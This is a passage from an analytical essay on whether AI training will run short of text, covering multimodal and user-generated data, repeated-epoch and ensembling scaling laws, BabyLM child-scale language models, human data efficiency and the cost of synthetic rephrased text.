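Video has a clearer advantage in physical prediction. Tong and colleagues trained a model to predict what a robot's camera would see after a movement, given four earlier frames. Adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video to 50 billion tokens of robot navigation data gave better results than doubling the navigation data. In another experiment with a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, performance levelled off once navigation data made up 1% of the mixture. The model had apparently learned from general video most of what it needed to know about how a scene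 changes as the viewer moves.

Some skills require paired data, such as video matched with text that describes it, rather than separate collections of each. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, trained small models on images of digits and recordings of spoken digits. One task was to add the digit in the image to the digit in the recording and give the last digit of the sum, which is impossible from either alone. The models learned this only from paired examples, and only after about 2,900 distinct pairs and about 40,000 exposures to them. Extra unpaired data never helped with this task. If the same holds for large models, a surgeon's video without an account of what the surgeon is doing, or why, may lack what a developer wants from it.

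Adding vision to a language model carelessly can also weaken its other abilities. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026), fine-tuning a small Qwen model on image-text examples lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 23.5 points, or by 18.6 points when the model was first trained on raw video. Mixing in ordinary text is known to limit such losses, but the fine-tuning data contained none.

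### Data that grows with use

The data sources discussed so far consist of material that has already been recorded. Conversations with users, logs of AI agents, recordings of experts and robot experience accumulate as people use AI or choose to collect them. Developers publish little about how much of this data they hold, so the scale of all four sources in 2026 is largely guesswork.

*Conversations.* OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in early 2024, but most of the human contribution is in what users type. If 500 million people each typed 100 words a day to chatbots, they would write about 23 trillion tokens a year, less than a tenth of the effective stock of public text. These conversations are valuable because users correct the model. When a user replies that the code crashed or that the answer missed the point, the developer gets information about the model's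 own mistakes that no web page contains. Privacy law and users' choices limit how much of this a developer may keep, and business customers have strong reasons to forbid training on their data.

Most of the words in an agent log come from the model itself, but the new information comes from outside, such as an error message, a failed experiment or a customer's refusal. Unlike tasks built for reinforcement learning, these logs record real jobs, including their vague instructions and missing files. Villalobos and colleagues expect that learning from interaction will eventually be necessary for models to surpass human knowledge of the real world, so agent logs are also relevant to the ceiling version of the objection. However, the most useful logs are likely to contain customers' trade secrets.

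*Recorded expert work.* Suppose 10,000 researchers thought aloud at 130 words a minute for eight hours a day, 250 days a year. They would produce about 195 billion tokens, roughly a two-thousandth of a 400-trillion-token stock. As a way to postpone the data wall that is worthless. As a record of how researchers choose between experiments, it might exceed everything of the kind on the public web. (Whether people can say aloud how they make such choices is another matter.)

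Robots can record the action that caused each change and the forces involved, which video doesn't capture, but they are slow and expensive to run. The navigation result suggests that a developer might need only a small amount of robot data on top of general video. However, that task was steering a camera around a building, which is much easier than precise handling such as threading a needle.

### Quantity or coverage

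Of these sources, only private text could directly and substantially relieve a shortage in the quantity of text, but it is the most restricted by law and divided ownership. Video is abundant and easier to obtain, but the experiments give no reason to treat a video token as equivalent to a text token. A developer who has run out of text can use video to teach a model other things, but has little reason to expect much lower text loss.

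Visual and robot data ease a shortage of *coverage* where the missing skill is physical, which addresses part of LeCun's complaint about training on language alone. For research skill, which matters more to a software intelligence explosion, the relevant sources are agent logs and recorded expert work. Both are tiny compared with the web, but that matters little for coverage. AI companies are also unusually well placed to collect them, because they employ the researchers whose judgement they most need to record and already store the code, experiment logs and internal discussions on their own servers.

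## Learning more from the same text

A developer that cannot get more text can still use more computing power on the text it has, by making several passes over it, training a larger model on it, or training many models on it and combining their predictions. These methods are directly relevant to the quantity version of the objection, which depends on how much a model learns from each page.

### What a second reading is worth

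The best-known estimate comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some on fresh text throughout and others on a smaller corpus for several epochs. (An epoch is one full pass through the training data.) They assumed that on each pass a model picks up a fixed share of the information it has not yet learned, so every pass is worth slightly less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives approximately

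*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*₀ × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*₀)).

Here *U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass, and *D*′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The estimated value of the constant *R*₀ is 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the last.

Suppose a developer makes four passes over 100 billion tokens. Then *R* is 3, and

*D*′ = 100 billion × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4))] ≈ 373 billion.

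A model that makes four passes over 100 billion tokens processes 400 billion tokens and benefits as much as it would from 373 billion new ones, a loss of only 7%. Sixteen passes would be worth about 1.06 trillion new tokens instead of 1.6 trillion, and no number of passes could be worth more than 1.64 trillion.

Direct comparisons suggest that a model can train on the same text a few times and learn almost as much as it would from new text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that in much smaller models, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh ones.

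### When repetition does harm

After enough passes over the same text, a model starts to memorise accidental details, such as the exact wording of particular pages, and its predictions on new text get worse. This is called overfitting. The 2023 formula can't represent it, because in the formula extra passes can become worthless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore left most of the runs that overfitted out of their fit. They suspected that better training settings would prevent overfitting.

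Repeating text can do a lot of damage. Chai and Xiong could compare many of their repeated runs with single-pass runs, and in about a quarter of these comparisons, the model trained on the text repeatedly was worse than the one trained on it once.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, proposed a correction after training hundreds of models with between 15 million and 1 billion parameters. They started from the Chinchilla law, the formula behind the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the result is

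*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/[*U*(1 + *R*)]^β + *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*.

- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- *A*/*N*^α is the loss from having too few parameters, and shrinks as the model grows.
- *B*/[*U*(1 + *R*)]^β is the loss from too little training. It counts a repeated token as fully equal to a fresh one.
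- *P* × *R* × *N*/*U* is the overfitting penalty. It rises with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. *P* depends on how the developer trains the model.

With one pass, *R* is zero and so is the penalty. With each further pass, the third term falls by less while the fourth keeps growing, so at some point another pass raises the loss. Lovelace and colleagues got a closer fit from a version with more constants, in which doubling the repeats more than doubles the penalty.

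They also used their law to choose a model. Given 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the Chinchilla law recommends 700 million parameters and ten epochs, whereas theirs recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. They trained both. The first reached a perplexity of 20.4 and the second 17.7. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better.)

The exact form of the law is still unsettled. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant, 2026) proposed an alternative that predicted larger runs better on all five sets of published language-model results it was tested on. But in all of these laws, the harm from repetition depends on how large the model is relative to its corpus, so no single repetition constant can be right for every model.

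This dependence explains some results that look contradictory. When Chai and Xiong trained ever larger models on one fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When they enlarged the corpus along with the model, the best number barely changed. They also calculated that repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones after about five epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. If that holds for large models, companies could usefully repeat data more times when training the heavily overtrained models they sell than when training compute-optimal ones.

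### Heavier regularisation and more models

Techniques that discourage overfitting are called regularisation. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a learned pattern lasts only if the data keep reinforcing it. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant *P* by about 70%. The higher value made models slightly worse when they were trained on the text only once, which helps explain why developers with plenty of text had settled on the lower one.

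Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how good a model can get with limited text and unlimited computing power. They used only 200 million tokens of web text. Their baseline was the usual approach, with the number of epochs, learning rate and model size tuned. It soon stopped improving, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

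They then tuned weight decay as well. The best setting for their larger models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual value, and with it, each increase in model size lowered the loss. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model, compared with 3.75 for the best baseline.

Kim and colleagues got even better results from ensembling, in which they trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and page order, and averaged their predictions. Together, three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the 3.43 they projected for a single model of unlimited size. One theory they cite is that a text contains many overlapping clues to the next word, that a single model tends to learn only some of them, and that separately trained models learn different ones.

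To express these gains as data, they worked out how much text the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Data saving over the tuned baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model of 1.4 billion parameters, heavy weight decay | 2.09× | Trained |
| One model of unlimited size, heavy weight decay | 2.29× | Extrapolated |
| Five models of 1.4 billion parameters | 3.75× | Trained |
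| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 5.17× | Extrapolated |

The usually quoted figure of 5.17 is therefore a limit that nobody has reached, but the measured figure of 3.75 is still a large saving.

An ensemble of eight models costs eight times as much to run as a single member, which would be a serious problem for a company with millions of users. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one, removes most of that cost. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained one new model of the same size as each member on the mixture. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model. Even when the teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model, the student outperformed it, which is surprising because the teacher had no information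 beyond the original text. Keeping the real text in the mixture appears to explain why the student improved, while models in the experiments on model collapse deteriorated.

The team also tested a more practical case by continuing to train Llama 3.2, an existing Meta model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. But some of that gain came from ordinary tuning. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use these smaller batches.

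### Slowrun and the choice of baseline

In March 2026 the research company Q Labs announced a larger reduction in the data needed. Its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes an open challenge to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens with no limit on computing power. Within a few weeks, an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, 18 billion parameters in total, matched a standard model trained on 1 billion tokens. The recipe also ran some of each model's middle layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

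A later paper from the company, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), explains how the challenge measures data efficiency. The organisers trained reference models on between 100 million and 2 billion tokens and recorded the best loss at each corpus size. They then use these results to estimate how many tokens the reference models need to match an entry's loss. Eight models trained for 32 epochs each reached a loss of 3.048, which the reference models reach at 997 million tokens, so the data saving is about 10×.

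But the reference models are a weak standard. Mandal and colleagues report that one ordinary pass with their model gave a loss of 3.80, which corresponds to about 230 million tokens on the curve. Four passes gave 3.37, or about 400 million. So a single, conventionally trained model accounts for a factor of 4 in Slowrun's 10×, and the ensemble and the hundreds of further passes add the remaining factor of 2.5. Kim and colleagues' baseline already included tuned repetition, so their 3.75× is much closer to Slowrun's 10× than it looks.

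*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of how much the baseline matters. Earlier researchers had found that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words, made far better use of scarce text than ordinary models. Xu and colleagues found the same with the usual amount of weight decay, where the diffusion model's loss was 3.60 and the ordinary model's was 3.88. Strong weight decay eliminated this advantage, lowering the diffusion model's loss to 3.48 and the ordinary model's to 3.42. Hiding random words still helped a little when added to the training of ordinary, well-regularised models, with about the same effect as 1.3 times as much text.

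The method in *q0* mainly reduces the computing needed to make up for limited data. It builds the ensemble from copies of a model saved at many points during a long run, rather than training every member from scratch, and trains each new copy partly to imitate the one before. It matched the eight-model ensemble with 56 epochs of training in total instead of 256. With 960 epochs it reached a data saving of 12.9×. The loss fell by only 0.06 between the 10× and 12.9× results, but the reference curve is nearly flat there, so a small improvement counts as a lot of text. Average accuracy on three easy tests of science and common sense rose from 64.4% to 66.0%.

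### Whether more computing keeps helping

If extra computing power eventually made models worse, a fixed corpus would impose a hard limit. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier recipes had this defect. On 100 million tokens, a recipe based on Lovelace and colleagues' law reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations. Following the same recipe with a larger budget produced a worse model.

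They blamed the earlier recipe for keeping weight decay fixed, although larger models and longer training need more of it, and for leaving out ensembles. Baron and colleagues tuned the settings for 110 combinations of corpus, model size and number of epochs, and derived rules for adjusting them. They also added a term for the number of ensemble members to the scaling law. Their recipe reached a loss of 3.27 at 10¹⁹ operations and below 3.20 at 10²⁰, which is 12 times the largest compute budget they had used to derive it.

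Better settings alone only delayed the rise in loss. Ensembling eliminated it within the range tested. As the compute budget grows, the recipe soon stops using larger models or more epochs and puts nearly all the compute into training more ensemble members.

### What carries over to frontier training

The ensembling experiments that trained models from scratch all used between 25 million and 1.6 billion unique tokens, about four to six orders of magnitude less than the 15 trillion in Llama 3's training set. Kim and colleagues have some reason to expect their data savings to persist at larger scales. They repeated their experiments at 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves for the different recipes fall at nearly the same rate, which implies that the savings are a constant multiple at every scale. But the curves are fitted to only four dataset sizes spanning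 a factor of eight, which is a weak basis for extrapolating by a factor of ten thousand. Lovelace and colleagues, whose models had at most a billion parameters, say they cannot confirm that their constants hold at frontier scale.

Compute is a more immediate obstacle. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Slowrun's eight models took about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations to train, 26 times as many as one model of the same size would need to train once on a billion fresh tokens. Each model had 18 parameters per token of its corpus, whereas compute-optimal training would use one parameter for every 20 tokens. Keeping those proportions with a 15-trillion-token corpus would take about 6 × 10³⁰ operations, some 60,000 times the 10²⁶ that Anthropic reported as an upper bound for most of its 2026 models. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the rate that Kim and colleagues cite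 for pretraining, it would take eight years to grow that much.

Training for a few more epochs with heavier weight decay would give part of the benefit for far less compute than an ensemble, and may be all that makes sense for general web text for years. Baron and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that a second ensemble member becomes worthwhile once the compute budget exceeds about 1.4 × 10⁴ × *U*^1.9 operations, where *U* is the number of unique tokens. They fitted this rule on only 25 to 400 million tokens. If it holds at far larger scales, a developer with 10²⁶ operations should ensemble only if it has fewer than about 320 billion unique tokens.

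Many valuable collections are smaller than that, including most collections of expert mathematics and the 195 billion tokens that 10,000 researchers might produce by thinking aloud for a year. These methods may therefore help more with shortages of quality and coverage than with a shortage of web pages. The Llama experiment, which used 4 billion tokens of mathematics, is modest evidence for that. It is also one of the few tests on anything harder than predicting text or answering easy questions. None of these experiments shows whether an ensemble gets better at long research tasks.

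Suppose the savings nevertheless carried over in full and developers could afford them. The table shows how long they would delay the data wall if demand for text grew by 2.4× a year (the historical rate), 2× (the rate implied by fourfold growth in compute-optimal training budgets), or 1.3× (a slow rate).

| Data saving | Demand grows 2.4× a year | 2× a year | 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75× (largest in Kim and colleagues' trained models) | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 5.0 years |
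| 5× | 1.8 years | 2.3 years | 6.1 years |
| 10× | 2.6 years | 3.3 years | 8.8 years |

The bottom row overstates Slowrun's effect. Villalobos and colleagues' effective stock already includes the gain from training on text several times, so using the full 10× would count part of that gain twice. The factor of 2.5 that Slowrun gained beyond four passes would add about one year at the historical rate.

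Each saving also works only once. After a fivefold improvement, demand keeps growing from the new level, and at 2.4× a year developers would need another fivefold improvement every 22 months to keep up. Human researchers might not sustain that pace for long, but automated researchers might, at least for a while, because experiments on 100 million tokens take little enough compute to run in large numbers, and a better training recipe is the kind of software improvement that a software intelligence explosion is supposed to produce.

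## Why people learn language from far less data

The largest data saving in those experiments was about thirteenfold, but people do far better. A child speaks fluently after hearing roughly 10 to 100 million words, while developers train large language models on trillions of tokens.

### The size of the gap

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimates that a child is likely to hear at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Children in homes with little talk hear about a tenth as much. A 20-year-old who also read two or three books a week for much of their youth might have taken in 400 million words. These figures are rough, but the true ones can't be much higher. By the calculation in *AI Learning Efficiency*, even 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day would come to only 105 million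 words by the age of four.

The table shows how many times more words went into GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and Llama 3, counting 0.8 words per token.

| Person | Words taken in | GPT-3 (500 billion tokens) | Llama 3 (15 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen reader aged 20 | 400 million | 1,000× | 30,000× |
| Five-year-old, much talk at home | 60 million | 7,000× | 200,000× |
| Five-year-old, little talk at home | 6 million | 70,000× | 2,000,000× |

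Frank, using the models of 2023, estimates the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, says it is close to a millionfold. He compares the 200 million tokens a person encounters by adulthood with training sets of tens to hundreds of trillions, but only the top of that range gives a ratio near a million. Several developers have published counts of 6 to 15 trillion tokens, which would make the ratio 30,000 to 75,000.

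The gap grew thirtyfold between GPT-3 and Llama 3 because Meta used more text, not because its model learned less from each page. A better test of data efficiency is to give a model about as much language as a child gets and see what it learns.

### Language models on a child's budget

BabyLM is an annual competition, first held in 2023, to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a corpus that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simplified encyclopedia articles. One of the main tests, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single detail, which makes one grammatical and the other not. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score nearly 90%.

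On BLiMP, the first round seemed to close most of the gap. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning design scored 85% after training on 100 million words and 80% after 10 million. Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on vastly more text, scored 84%. RoBERTa-Base, which is older and much smaller than Llama 2, scored 87%, so BLiMP evidently can't measure most of what the extra text and parameters add.

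The winners predicted hidden words from the context on both sides, instead of predicting only the next word, and they made an extraordinary number of passes over the text: more than 450 for the larger corpus and more than 2,000 for the smaller. When the organisers repeated the training with 20 passes, scores fell only slightly. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined both kinds of prediction and reached 81% on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. (A third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model, so it drew indirectly on far more human text than the limit suggests.)

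In 2025 the organisers capped training at ten passes, and progress was slight. They retrained GPT-BERT under the new rules as a baseline (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). On 100 million words, the winning entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, behind the baseline's 63.0. On 10 million words, the winner beat the baseline by 58.3 to 57.3 by hiding hard-to-predict words from the model more often than easy ones. The most popular idea was curriculum learning, which presents simple text before difficult text, as a parent might. It had brought only marginal gains in the first round, according to Wilcox and colleagues, and in 2025 it produced none of the best results.

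An AI research system led the smaller track of the 2026 leaderboard on 8 September. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* that their system, the Qiushi Engine, surveyed the literature, devised training methods, ran the experiments and analysed the results itself. Its best model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from anyone else. The leading models were still weak outside grammar. They scored between 36 and 41 on a test of physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5.

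### What stays missing

A large model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Models trained on only as many words as a child hears can't do this, known as in-context learning, reliably. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to test such models with prompts instead of training them further on each task, but had to give up the idea. They cite research in which the circuits for in-context learning, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it, formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is at least 20 times the size of the larger BabyLM corpus. Frank points out that a child who has heard far fewer words can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

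Researchers also disagree about how well these models learn grammar. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is", because the first belongs to the clause about barking. Linguists have long argued that children hear too few such sentences to work out the rule without inborn help. Wilcox and colleagues found that BabyLM entries did about as well on constructions from that debate as on the rest of BLiMP. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed tests aimed at the disputed constructions and found much weaker results. Models with the GPT-2 design were barely better than chance at forming questions, whether they were trained on 10 million or 50 million words, although studies suggest that children have adult-like syntax by the time they have heard about 50 million. The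 design may explain part of this failure, since GPT-2 also trails the best BabyLM models on BLiMP by about ten points.

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on the speech individual children heard, transcribed from home videos recorded from the child's viewpoint. The videos came from 20 English-speaking families with children aged 6 months to 3 years. GPT-2 models trained on a single family's speech averaged 55% on a grammar test with a simple vocabulary, and a model trained on all 20 families' speech scored 67%. Every model scored at chance on basic world knowledge. Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families differed by several points, and models tended to do better when the speech was more consistently structured and covered a wider range of contexts.

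These models had much less to learn from than the children did. The largest family's transcript has about 725,000 tokens, roughly what a child hears in one or two months at the 3 to 7 million words a year that Wilcox and colleagues cite. But more speech of the same kind may not supply the missing world knowledge. World knowledge improved when Feng and colleagues trained models on up to 200 million words of conversations between children and adults invented by GPT-4, but they suspect that these conversations are richer and more varied than talk at home.

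### Sight, choice and conversation

Children can see and touch the things that people talk about. Patel estimates that counting this sensory input would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would close much of the gap. He doubts that this input explains human intelligence, because people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others. Gwern adds in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that most sensory input is redundant, as when someone sits in the same room for hours. The blogger dynomight mentions a person known in the research literature as KS, who was born without a sense of touch or body position and is still reasonably intelligent.

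All these people had other senses, so the cases show only that no single sense is essential. Words may still need some connection to things outside language. But sight probably doesn't account for most of the gap, because adding images to a model's training barely improved its handling of text in the experiments described earlier.

Children also choose what to attend to, which could in principle greatly reduce the data they need. A learner trying to find a number between 1 and 1,000 needs about ten questions if it can ask whether the number is above a value of its choosing, but may need hundreds if the values are random. Gwern accepts that this kind of active learning could in theory explain the whole gap, but observes that children often choose badly, watching the same video hundreds of times or exploring a new game almost at random. This is casual observation, and a toddler may well learn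 something new from watching a video again.

The BabyLM results give a little support to the idea that active choice helps. Bazin and colleagues note that ordering text by a human measure of difficulty has not reliably helped, but letting the model's own predictions guide training has made a substantial difference. The 2025 winner that concentrated on hard words is an example, though it led by one point.

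Conversation might help children learn because adults simplify their speech, respond to what the child says and correct mistakes. In one of the 2025 baselines, a larger model rewrote a GPT-2 model's attempts to continue a text, and the GPT-2 model then trained on the corrections. It averaged 54.1 on the language tasks, slightly below the 55.4 of a GPT-2 baseline trained only on the corpus. It scored higher, 20.4 against 17.1, on measures of how closely a model resembles human readers and learners. The result is only weak evidence against the social explanation, because text corrections leave out much of what a parent does, such as pointing at a dog while naming it.

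Simplified speech to children probably explains little of the difference on its own. According to Bazin and colleagues, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on the BLiMP grammar test whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. They also cite a study of the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people whose children hear very little speech addressed to them.

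### A better learning rule or a bigger network

Neurons may use a better learning rule than backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust each parameter of an artificial network. Researchers have proposed biologically realistic rules since 1949, but Gwern notes that none has outperformed backpropagation. The brain's advantage could still come from something else, such as what it tries to predict or how it stores memories.

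Size is another candidate, because larger models learn more from each page. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel guesses that frontier models have around 5 trillion parameters. But by the Chinchilla law, size alone can't make up the difference. Its model-size term is *A*/*N*^α, with α about 0.34, and its data term for a single pass is *B*/*D*^β, with β about 0.28. In compute-optimal training, the model-size term is β/α, or about 0.82, times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would eliminate the model-size term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss returned to its old value. The amount of text could then shrink by a factor of

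1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten, and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve altogether.

The calculation assumes that developers keep training models in the usual way. Gwern instead proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied datasets with large parameter updates and strong regularisation. This might force a network to discard memorised details and learn general rules, much as people forget the wording of a page but remember its point. The gains from heavy regularisation described earlier offer some support for this idea, but they come from much smaller models. Gwern presents the idea as speculation and suggests testing it on models with several trillion parameters.

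### Evolution as a training run

Children may also be born with a head start. Frank describes theories that infants are born with concepts of objects, agents and events, or with brain wiring that lets them form such concepts quickly. Comparing a child with an untrained network leaves out this head start, which evolution could have produced over hundreds of millions of years. The linguists van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro argue that training a language model resembles very fast evolution more than learning. On that view, what a model learns after pretraining corresponds to what a child learns growing up.

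Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, whereas the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome is actually closer to 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters carries two bits. That is about one bit for every 16,000 connections in the brain, so genes can't set the strength of each connection separately. Patel thinks evolution supplied something more like the training settings and loss functions, and that each person still does the equivalent of training the parameters within one lifetime.

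Natural selection is also a very inefficient way to learn. The only feedback is how many offspring survive, and an animal with a slightly better memory may die in an accident before it breeds. In pretraining, by contrast, every token contributes to a calculated adjustment of the parameters. The human and chimpanzee lines separated perhaps seven million years ago, so selection has had fewer than 300,000 generations, at 25 years each, to produce whatever is distinctive about human learning. Algebra and programming are so recent that selection can hardly have prepared anyone for them.

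These replies make it unlikely that people inherit much knowledge, but they leave open how hard the learning method was to find, because even a short program can take a very long search to discover. dynomight largely agrees that evolution had data and computation that would be very hard to copy, but wonders whether evolution ever optimised hard for intelligence. If it didn't, the method may be fairly simple.

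Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill. If pretraining gives a model what evolution gave people, a pretrained model should need about as little data to learn a new skill as an educated adult does. Instead, developers pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria, and a model may attempt a task hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would practise a textbook problem once or twice.

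### What models know and how fast they learn in a prompt

Part of the gap arises because the comparison counts how many words a person or model takes in, but not how much each learns. Gwern points out that even a mediocre language model from 2024 has far broader knowledge than any individual. If we generously assume that a model trained on Llama 3's 12 trillion words learned as much as 1,000 people with no overlap in what they knew, it would have used 12 billion words per person, still 30 times as many as Frank's 20-year-old reader. Breadth could therefore explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

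Children and models also take different tests. Frank notes that researchers usually give models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a gap under fairer tests, because adults can pass most of the evaluations that models take, even though they have encountered far less language.

Pretrained models also learn quickly from material in a prompt. Gwern cites an experiment in which a model learned an unfamiliar language from a book, and argues that in like-for-like comparisons artificial networks learn from small amounts of data about as well as people do. This fits the analogy between pretraining and evolution better than Patel's examples do. However, while a person who learns a new programming language keeps it, a model loses what it learned in a prompt when the session ends unless developers save it or train on it, and training again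 requires a lot of data.

### What the human case proves

People can hold a conversation, follow an argument and learn a new game without taking in trillions of tokens, so far greater data efficiency is physically possible. The effective stock of public text, at 300 trillion tokens, is about 600,000 times what the 20-year-old reader has taken in. If training sets would otherwise grow 2.4-fold a year, a thousandfold gain in data efficiency would postpone the data wall by about eight years, and a 30,000-fold gain by nearly twelve.

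People's ability to learn language from far less data than language models use is evidence against the quantity version of the objection. It isn't evidence against the ceiling version, because people still end up at human level despite learning this efficiently.

Researchers can also know that a method exists and still be far from finding it. Gwern observes that neuroscience has given little practical help to the designers of artificial networks, and the BabyLM rounds since 2023 have brought gains of a few points. Frank has a more hopeful explanation for the slow progress, which is that data efficiency was never a priority while developers could improve their models by adding text. Developers have less reason to neglect it as text runs short.

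AI systems could test research ideas much faster than people can, but speed helps only if they have good ideas to test. Patel leaves open whether AI systems that lack human data efficiency could discover how to achieve it. Qiushi Engine is an early example of such a system working on this problem, and so far it leads the other BabyLM entries by 0.45 points.

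## Machine-written text made from human text

Nobody yet knows how to train a language model on as little text as a person needs, but developers can use models to write more text. This synthetic data now makes up around half of some pretraining corpora. Most of it either restates human documents or draws on what a model learned from them, so its effect on the data wall depends on how much more training it lets developers get from the same human text.

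### Rephrasing and textbook-style generation

In rephrasing, a developer has a model rewrite a real document in a different form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, while keeping the same information. The developer discards outputs that are cut short or garbled and mixes the rest with ordinary web text. NVIDIA researcher Eric Tramel gives an example in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026). In the original sentence, California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly one-fifth of it from solar power. In the new version, the state's grid "produced roughly 285 terawatt-hours" and solar power supplied close to 20%.

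Textbook-style generation needs no source document. The developer starts from a list of topics or keywords and asks a model for a chapter on each, with explanations, worked examples and exercises. The model has to supply the facts from what it learned in training, so it may invent some.

Many pipelines combine human-written and machine-written text. For *K2-Horizon*, developers collected about 6 million questions and retrieved eight web documents for each. A model then used the documents to write lesson plans, legal memoranda, project plans and other texts, totaling 3.18 trillion tokens.

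Generating text costs less than training on it. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, compared with six per token in training. A rewriter with *N*ᵣ parameters has to read the source and then write a version of about the same length, which takes 4*N*ᵣ operations per rewritten token. If a fraction *R* of the training tokens are rewrites, the total is

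*C* = 6*ND* + 4*N*ᵣ*RD*.

This formula comes from *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). If a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter produces 32% of the text for a 22-billion-parameter model, rewriting adds less than 2% to the compute needed for training. If the rewriter is as large as the model, rewriting adds 21%.

Textbook-style generation skips the reading step, so with the same generator it takes about half as many operations per token. But it has usually relied on large generators, because the generator must supply the facts. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compares the GPU-hours used to produce several datasets. Cosmopedia, an open imitation of Microsoft's synthetic textbooks, took more than 10,000 GPU-hours for 25 billion tokens. The paper's own rephrased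 dataset, FinePhrase, took about 14,700 GPU-hours for 486 billion tokens, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Rephrasing also takes a lot of compute when the generator is large. An earlier project used a 70-billion-parameter model and spent about 352,000 GPU-hours on 400 billion tokens.

Generating a trillion tokens at FinePhrase's speed would cost $75,000 to $90,000 if GPUs rent for $2.50 to $3 an hour. Ten million typists might write 90 trillion tokens in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Generating that many by machine would cost about $7 million to $8 million. Price is therefore no obstacle, and the useful measure of generated text is how much a model learns from it.

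### From billions to trillions of tokens

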